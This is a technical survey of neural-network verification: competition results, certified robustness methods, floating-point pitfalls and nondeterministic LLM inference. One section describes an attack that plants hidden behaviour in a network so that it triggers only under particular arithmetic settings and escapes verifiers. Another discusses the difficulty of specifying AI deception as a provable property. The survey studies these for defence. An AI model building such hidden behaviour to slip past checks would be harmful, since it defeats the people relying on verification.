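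The verifier α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025 and again in July 2026. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. The 2026 figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked verifiers | 7 | 13 |
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
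| Questions settled by the winner | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| of which proofs | 1,493 | 1,982 |
| of which counterexamples | 1,082 | 1,182 |

The questions change from year to year, so the higher total in 2026 does not by itself show progress. ACAS Xu is a better guide because its networks and properties have stayed the same. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved 139 and refuted 47, taking at most 116 seconds on each. The competition's hardware is newer and includes graphics processors, so better algorithms explain only part of the gain. Some of the refutations are unsurprising because the competition applies properties 2 to 4 to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out.

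The winner settled 94% of the 3,373 regular questions in 2026. That rate may not hold for the questions an engineer might have about a network, because the proposers select questions that verifiers have some hope of answering. Some proposers also make their benchmarks harder on purpose. One benchmark samples 60 questions about image classifiers, most of them slow to settle, and the winner answered 38. Its proposer had earlier run α,β-CROWN on 10,000 questions per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. Widening one of these networks raised the number of timeouts from 658 to 1,433.

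A deliberately basic entrant called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes. It runs a gradient attack, tries linear relaxation without any splitting, and then stops. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Counterexamples for these networks are therefore often easy to find, but most of the proofs need methods that use more computation.

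Vibecheck placed second in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers, while the winner gave one. Writing a strong verifier used to take years of specialist work and evidently now takes much less. The size of the networks that verifiers can handle is still a harder limit to overcome.

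### What verifiers have proved

The benchmarks cover a wider range of properties than local robustness. The table gives the winner's results on five of them in 2026.

| Property | Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Classifiers for photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Output range | Controller for a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
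| Error limits and monotonicity | Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Control certificate | Controller for a simplified drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct class throughout a region | Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

An output-range property limits what a network can return. For the taxiing aircraft, the controller's output must stay within a margin of the output of a much simpler linear formula. Monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers the output. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a search should not give a lower estimate when the search becomes broader.

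A control certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system, somewhat like its energy. If the number falls at every step, the system settles down. The benchmark combines the controller, the certificate and a model of the drone's motion into one network. A verifier can then check that the number falls for every state in a region, instead of only along a few simulated flights. This check does not show that the real drone moves as the model predicts.

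The safeNLP benchmark comes closest to language models. One of its two classifiers detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. The first task matters because European law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Sentence-BERT, an existing language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies.

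In safeNLP, each region to check is the smallest box containing the embeddings of several versions of a sentence. These versions are made by changing some of the sentence's characters and words and having another language model rephrase it. The property to check is that the classifier puts every point in the box in the correct class.

The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 questions, but 61% of the boxes contained a point that the classifier got wrong, even though the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such failures. The results have the same limits as those for the toxicity filters that Kezins and colleagues examined. A failing point may not correspond to any real sentence, and a proof does not cover a paraphrase whose embedding lies outside the box.

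### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the table has 37 million parameters. The 2026 competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it allow changes to only one pixel. Llama-3.3-70B, which Wadhwa and colleagues tested with BEAVER, has 70 billion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the largest network in the table and 500 times as many as VGG-16.

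The gap is larger than the parameter counts suggest. The 37-million-parameter network has at most 308 inputs, and its properties concern a single output number. In Llama-3.3-70B, each token enters as 8,192 numbers, so a 1,000-token prompt has about eight million input numbers.

Language models are also transformers, which contain operations harder to bound than ReLU. Attention, for example, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The competition includes two transformers that classify images. Their designers kept them small, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Llama-3.3-70B has about 900,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two.

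### Proofs based on how a network works

General-purpose verifiers do not use knowledge of how a network solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure a trained network follows, and a correct explanation might allow a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this idea on small transformers trained to return the largest of K numbers.

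Suppose K is 4 and each number lies between 0 and 63. There are then 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would establish its exact accuracy, but this approach becomes hopeless as K grows. Now suppose the network works by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. In simplified form, a proof can check two things:

1. For every pair of numbers, the network pays more attention to the larger one, by at least some margin. This takes only 64² = 4,096 comparisons.
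2. When the network pays that much attention to a number, it returns that number, whatever the other inputs contribute.

If both hold for every number, the network is right on all 17 million inputs. If they hold only for some numbers, or only when the two largest numbers are far enough apart, the proof still gives a lower bound on accuracy.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. A program V(θ, E) takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy. A wrong explanation makes the bound weak or the proof long, but it cannot make the bound false, because the program checks every step against the weights. Gross and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound can be used to grade how faithful an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later works that use the method, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and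 Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The guarantee is deterministic, but it concerns average accuracy, so it offers little protection against someone who chooses the inputs.

The method is also hard to scale up. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and the remainder looks like noise. A proof has to allow for all of this noise pushing in the worst direction. If ten leftover terms can each shift a score by up to 0.1, the proof must cover a shift of 1, although terms with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3. These allowances compound through the calculation, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. They suggest estimating the typical effect instead of the worst one, but the result would not be a proof.

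Their transformers had a single layer and lacked two components that ordinary language models contain. Part of the proof was still almost as long as without the explanation. The work shows that understanding a network can shorten a proof about it, but nobody yet understands a large language model in nearly this much detail.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would need an exact specification of the property to prove. Such specifications exist for "return the largest number" and "never answer 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is straight ahead", but not for "the model does not deceive its users". The main difficulty is describing which outputs count as deceptive, since the inputs can be specified exactly, for example as "every prompt of up to 1,000 tokens".

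Whether a statement is deceptive depends on whether it is true, what the model has learned about its truth, and what the reader will conclude from it. A verifier checks conditions on the network's numerical inputs and outputs, which do not determine these things. For example, when a coding agent reports that it has fixed a fault, the same words could be true, an honest mistake or a lie. Users also sometimes want false statements, as in a story or a game that involves bluffing.

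Researchers can substitute a property that a computer can check, but each substitute leaves something out:

- A list of forbidden phrases is exact, but a model can deceive people in other words.
- A second network can score each answer for honesty, but the proof is then only about that score, as with BEAVER's checker for toxic text.
- A signal inside the model may correlate with lying. A verifier could in principle prove that this signal stays below a threshold, but the link between the signal and lying would still rest on examples. The guarantee would depend on an empirical estimate.

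Verification researchers already use learned specifications in simpler settings. Nobody has an exact formula for every realistic distortion of a handwritten digit, so one VNN-COMP benchmark uses a second network to generate slanted versions of each image. The 2026 winner proved the classifier was right on all the generated versions in 64 of 72 cases and found an error in each of the other eight. The proofs cover only the distortions the generating network can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

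Some social properties can be stated mathematically. Bollig gives the example of fairness, where a network should not use sensitive features to decide who gets credit or a job. A verifier can check that changing only an applicant's recorded ethnicity never changes the decision. But the network could still discriminate through a related feature such as the applicant's postcode. The verified property is narrower than what most people mean by fairness, so proving it could easily reassure people too much.

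## Exact and sampled certificates for image classifiers compared

General-purpose verifiers analyse networks that have already been trained, but they cannot handle large ones. Researchers have instead trained or designed image classifiers so that their local robustness is easy to prove. Some of these methods give deterministic guarantees and others give probabilistic ones, so the two can be compared on the same task. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within a given distance. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) sorts the methods into three families: training on relaxed bounds, Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing.

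Researchers measure distance in several ways. The maximum change is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74. That is about four times the largest Euclidean radius in the CIFAR-10 results below, so certified accuracies are comparable only when they use the same distance measure.

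### Training on interval bounds

Interval training lowers a proved upper limit on the true worst loss, whereas adversarial training lowers only the highest loss that a search finds. The training program passes the whole box of allowed images through the network using interval arithmetic, which gives a range for each class's score. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one scores between 2.0 and 3.0 and the wrong one between 1.0 and 2.4. In the worst case these ranges allow, the wrong class is ahead by 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.91. Training adjusts the weights to lower this limit. A limit below 0.69 proves that the correct class wins everywhere in the box.

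Training a network on its interval bounds favours weights that make those bounds tight. For positive x, the formulas x and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are the same function. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval arithmetic gives exactly that range for the first formula but 0.2 to 0.8 for the second, because it ignores that the two terms rise together. Ordinary training does not favour either formula.

Interval bounds are the loosest relaxation, but they work best for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to their relative smoothness, which makes them easier to optimise. The best recent methods mix the interval loss with an adversarial loss. The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to prove robustness after training.

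In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to imitate it on attacked images while keeping the interval loss low. The table shows percentages of CIFAR-10 test images, with distance measured by the largest change to any pixel value. It also includes SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for this measure, and the RobustBench leader from April 2026.

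| Network | Maximum change | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack (unproved) | Certified accuracy (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, seven layers | 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | About 0 |
| Trained with interval bounds, seven layers | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Adversarially trained, seven layers | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | About 0 |
| Trained with interval bounds, seven layers | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
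| SortNet | 8/255 | 54.84 | – | 40.39 |
| RobustBench leader | 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |

"About 0" means that the verifier α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images. These networks may well be robust at many images, but no one can prove it. Interval training makes the proofs possible. At 8/255, the second network's certified accuracy is less than one percentage point below its accuracy under attack, but the training lowers its ordinary accuracy by 20 points.

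Comparing certified networks with the leader's 73.71% exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by requiring proof. An adversarially trained network of the same design as the certified one reaches only 41.99%, so most of the gap seems to come from the leader's size and extra training images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* retuned four certified training methods and found that progress at 8/255 has stalled. Once well tuned, the original interval method reached a certified accuracy of 35.35%, compared with 35.27% for one of the strongest recent methods. The paper also shows that researchers commonly choose training settings using test images, which inflates published results.

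### Networks with a limited rate of change

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change. If F returns one score per class, L is a Lipschitz constant for F when

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, with both distances Euclidean. If we know L, a single run of the network yields a certificate:

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

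Suppose L = 1 and the two highest scores are 2.1 and 1.4. To change the class, an attacker has to close the gap of 0.7. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the second by 0.35 each, which moves the scores a distance of √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.49. Because L = 1, the image must change by at least as much, so no change smaller than 0.49 can alter the class.

Every standard network without attention layers has some Lipschitz constant, but a useful one is hard to find. The simple method multiplies the constants of all the layers. ReLU has a constant of 1, but a layer of weights can stretch distances in some directions. If each of 30 layers stretches distances by up to 1.5, the product is about 190,000 and the certified radius is practically zero, even if the whole network stretches distances far less. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the data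 without stretching it, so that the product stays at 1. They also have to train the network to keep a wide gap between the top two scores, because otherwise the certified radii are valid but tiny.

A wide gap between the class scores is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07 of the image. The Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24.

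Orthogonal matrices used to take a lot of computation to train, and most systems had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation by updating the weights in steps that keep the matrices orthogonal. They also replaced convolution, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image data, which preserve distances. Their largest network has two billion parameters, about 15 times as many as VGG-16 from the verifiers' competition.

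The method is hard to apply to language models because the output of attention can change arbitrarily fast, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Versions of attention that have one exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The formula for the radius also assumes exact arithmetic, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that rounding makes some certificates false.

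### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including one too large or complicated to analyse. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its standard form:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on a first small batch of copies and note the most common class, A.
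3. Run it on a second, larger batch and count how often it returns A.
4. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability of A under the noise, using the Clopper-Pearson method.
5. If p is above ½, return class A with a certified radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

The guarantee is about a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, which returns whichever class is most probable under the noise. The general formula for its radius uses a lower bound p_A for the top class and an upper bound p_B for the runner-up:

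R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. All other classes together have probability at most 1 − p_A, so we can use that for p_B. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The radius comes from the overlap between two clouds of noise. If an attacker moves the image a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud still overlaps the old one. So for any classifier, the probability of class A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, this probability is at least 91% after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1. It cannot fall to 50% until the move reaches 1.16.

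Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz argument too. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the smoothed class probability gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever the underlying network. The certificate is probabilistic only because nobody can compute the smoothed probability exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples.

### What can fail in a sampled certificate

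Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. An error occurs when an unusually favourable sample puts p above the true probability, so the stated radius may be too large. This chance applies to each image separately, so we should expect up to ten faulty bounds in 10,000 images. If the bound is correct, no attack within the radius can change the smoothed classifier's answer, so the 0.1% is not the chance that an attack succeeds.

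Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more samples. But lowering it need not take more samples if we accept a smaller certified radius. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the certified radius is 1.91 at a 0.1% error rate and 1.82 at an error rate of one in a million.

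Larger radii require many more copies. Even if every copy agrees, 1,000 copies give a radius of at most 2.5σ at the 0.1% error rate, and 100,000 give 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of smoothing use 1,000 images or fewer because of the computation required.

Chance also affects the classifier's predictions. The theorem concerns the majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies, while a real system votes over a limited number. In the example above, an attacker who moves the image by 1 can lower the probability of the correct class to 63%. The correct class then fails to win a majority of 100 copies about 0.5% of the time. To make errors less likely, a system can use more copies or return no answer when the vote is close.

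### Certified accuracy in Euclidean distance

The next table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Lipschitz network figures are from Hu and colleagues (2026), who added synthetic images to the training data for CIFAR-10. The smoothing figures are for the original 2019 method, and *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) lists those for CIFAR-10.

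| Images | Method | Euclidean radius | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.28 | 92.7 | 68.6 | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 | Deterministic |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing | 0.25 | Up to 83 | 61 | Probabilistic |
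| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | Deterministic |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | Deterministic |
| ImageNet | Smoothing | 1 | 57 | 37 | Probabilistic |

Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so some results at different radii can still be compared. On CIFAR-10, the Lipschitz network beats original smoothing, since it certifies more images at radius 0.28 than smoothing does at 0.25. On ImageNet, smoothing from 2019 is still well ahead of the Lipschitz network from 2026.

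Smoothing has also improved since 2019. Its main weakness is that ordinary classifiers perform poorly on noisy images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a remedy in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes the noise before the image is classified. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) did this with existing models and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. The best Lipschitz network certifies 41.2% at the much easier radius of 0.14. A deterministic guarantee for ImageNet currently means much lower accuracy, but the certificate takes one run of the network instead of many thousands.

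*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid most of the sampling by calculating how noise passes through a simplified, locally linear version of the network. The paper measures distance as the sum of all pixel changes, so its figures do not belong in either table. At a radius of 3, it reports a certified accuracy of 81.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it lists. A gain that large calls for caution, because a bound on a simplified network applies to the real one only if the simplification error is also proved to be within a limit.

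### Whether proof has to cost accuracy

In principle, a network can be both accurate and easy to certify with interval bounds. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved that for any continuous function f on a bounded region and any positive tolerance, there is a ReLU network that stays within the tolerance of f. For every box of inputs, the limits that interval arithmetic computes for this network differ from the true minimum and maximum of f on that box by no more than the tolerance. So if some continuous function classifies images robustly with a clear margin, a network exists that does the same and that interval bounds can certify. The theorem does not limit the network to a practical size or show that training will find it.

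Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem by Baader and colleagues, in which the network is constructed to suit a given function, because here the network is fixed before the specification is chosen.

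Their other result is stricter but covers only networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points that no such network can provably classify at that radius using interval analysis. The points are at least 2 apart, so the regions around them never overlap. The number of points needed grows in proportion to one divided by the radius. A proof therefore sometimes requires more layers, even when the classification task is simple.

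These theorems don't explain why networks trained with interval bounds lose so much accuracy. Plausibly, it is because accurate networks often rely on terms that cancel, as in ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), which interval training penalises. The limits apply only to interval bounds, which helps explain why recent methods check the trained network with a stronger verifier.

### The probability of a safe output

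Other verifiers bound the probability of a safe output over a distribution of inputs. Li and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and use a standard verifier to find those where every output is safe or every output is unsafe. As in BEAVER, the lower bound is the probability confirmed safe, and the upper bound adds the undecided probability. They place the cuts near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which leaves large boxes on either side that the verifier can decide immediately. They tested the method on ACAS Xu and a rocket lander's controller.

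Dividing the inputs becomes impractical when there are many of them. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits the problem by whether each ReLU unit's input is negative, and bounds the probability of each case. Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it outperformed earlier methods on problems with medium or large numbers of inputs. The probabilities are easy to compute for Gaussian inputs, but other distributions may require random sampling, which brings back a chance of error.

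Smoothing also relies on a Gaussian distribution, but this distribution describes noise that the system itself adds. Unlike the guarantees from these verifiers, smoothing's guarantee therefore holds against an attacker.

### What a certificate says about safety

A certificate is most useful when the system computes it during use. Suppose a classifier receives an image and certifies its answer within a radius of 0.3. If an attacker altered the image by less than 0.3 beforehand, the original lies inside that radius, so the alteration did not change the answer. A system could pass images with a small certified radius to a person. The system doesn't need the correct label for this, but as with any proof of local robustness, the certified answer may still be wrong.

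The certified changes are also very small by everyday standards. In an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a Euclidean radius of 1 lets an attacker change one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, or every value by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel changes it by a distance of at least 17 if it contains a vertical edge between black and white that is 100 pixels long. Most people would not notice this shift, but it is far outside the certified radius.

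Researchers can certify robustness to some of these changes separately. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites versions of smoothing for rotations and translations. Fog, a new camera or an unfamiliar kind of road sign would each need its own specification.

Brau and colleagues describe a similar certificate for text. It comes from a Lipschitz method that measures distance by the number of edits to the input, so it covers every text within a few edits of the original. This can protect a classifier from deliberate misspellings. It offers little protection against jailbreaks, because a user can ask for the same dangerous help in almost entirely different words.

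## Where proofs about networks have turned out wrong

A verifier can certify a false property because it has a bug. It can also prove a true theorem about a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed program rounds its numbers and behaves differently. Researchers have found both problems in leading verifiers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. Adding 1 to 1,000 gives 1,001, which the machine has to round to 1,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

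(1,000 + 1) − 1,000 = 0

(1,000 − 1,000) + 1 = 1

Real hardware typically keeps about 7 digits (32-bit numbers) or 16 digits (64-bit numbers), but the same thing happens with larger numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) adds the same eight numbers in random orders and gets 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of the correct total, which is zero.

A network adds up many numbers, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs the program processes at once. Changing the order can change the rounding, and so the result, usually by a tiny amount. But a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a tiny difference can change its answer when two scores are nearly equal.

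Rounding can also break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), mathematically never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

### Adversarial examples that a verifier had ruled out

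Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for adversarial examples against networks that a verifier had certified as robust. They trained one small classifier on handwritten digits and another on CIFAR-10, and checked both with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They adjusted the brightness of 32 images from each dataset until MIPVerify only just certified the network as robust, then searched for an adversarial example within the certified distance.

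They ran each network with five standard routines for its convolution layers. The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and routine. One fast routine, which makes larger rounding errors than the others, accounted for 32 of those successes.

Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so their rate of 82 in 320 does not estimate how often such failures occur in practice. But *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images as well.

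Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin for rounding error, such as by verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because the effect of rounding depends on the network, and an attacker who designs the network can magnify it. Looser bounds helped with ordinary networks. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images but for none of the borderline versions, so it produced no false proofs about them. But it falsely certified a network that Jia and Rinard then built specifically to make it fail.

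### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Some verifiers allow for their own rounding by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This makes them sound for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but not necessarily for the deployed program. On the three-digit machine, a verifier that computes (1,000 − 1,000) + 1 gets a range from 1 to 1. That range contains the true total, but a deployed program that computes (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 returns 0, which is outside it. If the verifier had used the program's order, its range would have been 0 to 10, which covers both results. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because it still analyses a different calculation from the one the program performs.

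*No Soundness in the Real World* describes an attack that exploits this gap. The attack gives a digit classifier hidden behaviour that appears only under certain kinds of arithmetic. On one GPU setup, a network altered this way classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

All eight verifiers the researchers tested detected the hidden behaviour in that network but missed it in two others. One of the two switched behaviour between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and its accuracy again fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. The other switched only under an unusual order of addition, which did not occur in any of the eight setups the researchers tried, so that failure is more theoretical.

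Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this. The attack matters most to a buyer who runs a verifier to decide whether to trust someone else's network.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Counterexamples can be unreliable too, even though anyone can check one by running the network on it. At the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another, which they had not noticed in earlier years. They therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that fell short of a violation by up to one millionth. The table shows the number of answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

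| Verifier | Strict scoring | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The other two verifiers, including the winner, had none under either rule. Unlike the others, SobolBox samples inputs instead of proving anything, and its own description calls its "property holds" answers unsound.

The higher counts in the last column are not clear evidence of mistakes, because a tolerance allows an input to count as a counterexample even when the output stays within the claimed bound. For example, if a network's output peaks at 1.9999995, the claim that it stays below 2 is true, but with a tolerance of one millionth, the input at that peak still counts as a counterexample.

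In 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that a counterexample overturns another verifier's proof only if it violates the specification, with no tolerance, when they run the network on it with fixed software. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but doesn't count against other verifiers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts repeatable within the competition, but that the verdicts still depend on the software and hardware.

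Ordinary bugs caused more trouble that year. The new verifier Agate had 955 incorrect or unsupported answers, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one. These counts may miss errors, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers in advance. If a verifier wrongly reports that a property is proved and no other verifier finds a counterexample, the answer is counted as correct.

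### Why a language model's answers vary without sampling

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even if it always chooses the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

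A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when it always picks the most likely token. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch affects how the software divides long sums among a GPU's cores. A busier server may therefore add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this change can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Variation is often blamed on the unpredictable order in which the cores finish, but Thinking Machines Lab shows that this is not the main cause, since the usual calculations give exactly the same result when a server repeats them on the same set of requests.

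The fix is to use the same order of addition for every batch size. This made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds without the fix, 55 seconds with a first version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted this approach.

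Answers can still change with the hardware or the software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number of GPUs, their version and the batch size all affect the output. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and even affect accuracy.

On a busy server, a model's token probabilities vary slightly with batch size, so a guarantee proved for one setup may not hold exactly for another. BEAVER, for example, computes its bounds from the token probabilities of one setup. Those bounds probably change very little with other batch sizes, but the proof doesn't show that.

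### Proofs that allow for rounding

If engineers know the exact precision and order of every operation in the deployed program, a verifier can follow the same steps and round its bounds outward, so that its proof covers the deployed network. The proof applies only to that setup, and switching to a faster convolution routine or a lower-precision chip may invalidate it. PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, is claimed to be sound under floating-point arithmetic only when it runs on a CPU, not on a GPU. Covering every possible order of operations would be much harder, and *No Soundness in the Real World* conjectures that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

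Exact arithmetic would avoid rounding, but it is slow. Both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use it, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

They also suggest restricting the network's numbers to a grid, so that every exact result is, for example, a multiple of 0.01. If rounding errors always stay below 0.005, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact value, whatever the order of addition. However, such networks need different training methods, which researchers have studied much less.

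### Verifying the program code

Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Tools already exist for verifying ordinary software, and Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs with known answers. The programs ranged from single activation functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Many networks use standard-library mathematical functions, such as tanh, whose code the tools do not normally have access to, but supplying that code barely helped. Some tools had improved a lot after an earlier version of the test came out, but for now this approach works only on much smaller networks than specialised verifiers can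 handle.

### Certificates that a small program can check

A modern verifier is a large program tuned for speed, which makes it hard to prove correct. But it can write out each proof as a certificate that a much smaller program can check. For the earlier network with two hidden units, the certificate would record the split at x₁ = x₂ and the inequalities to combine in each half. For example, where x₁ ≥ x₂, the output y is 2x₁, so doubling both sides of x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

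The verifier has to find a useful split into cases and the right way to combine the inequalities. The checker only confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them proves it.

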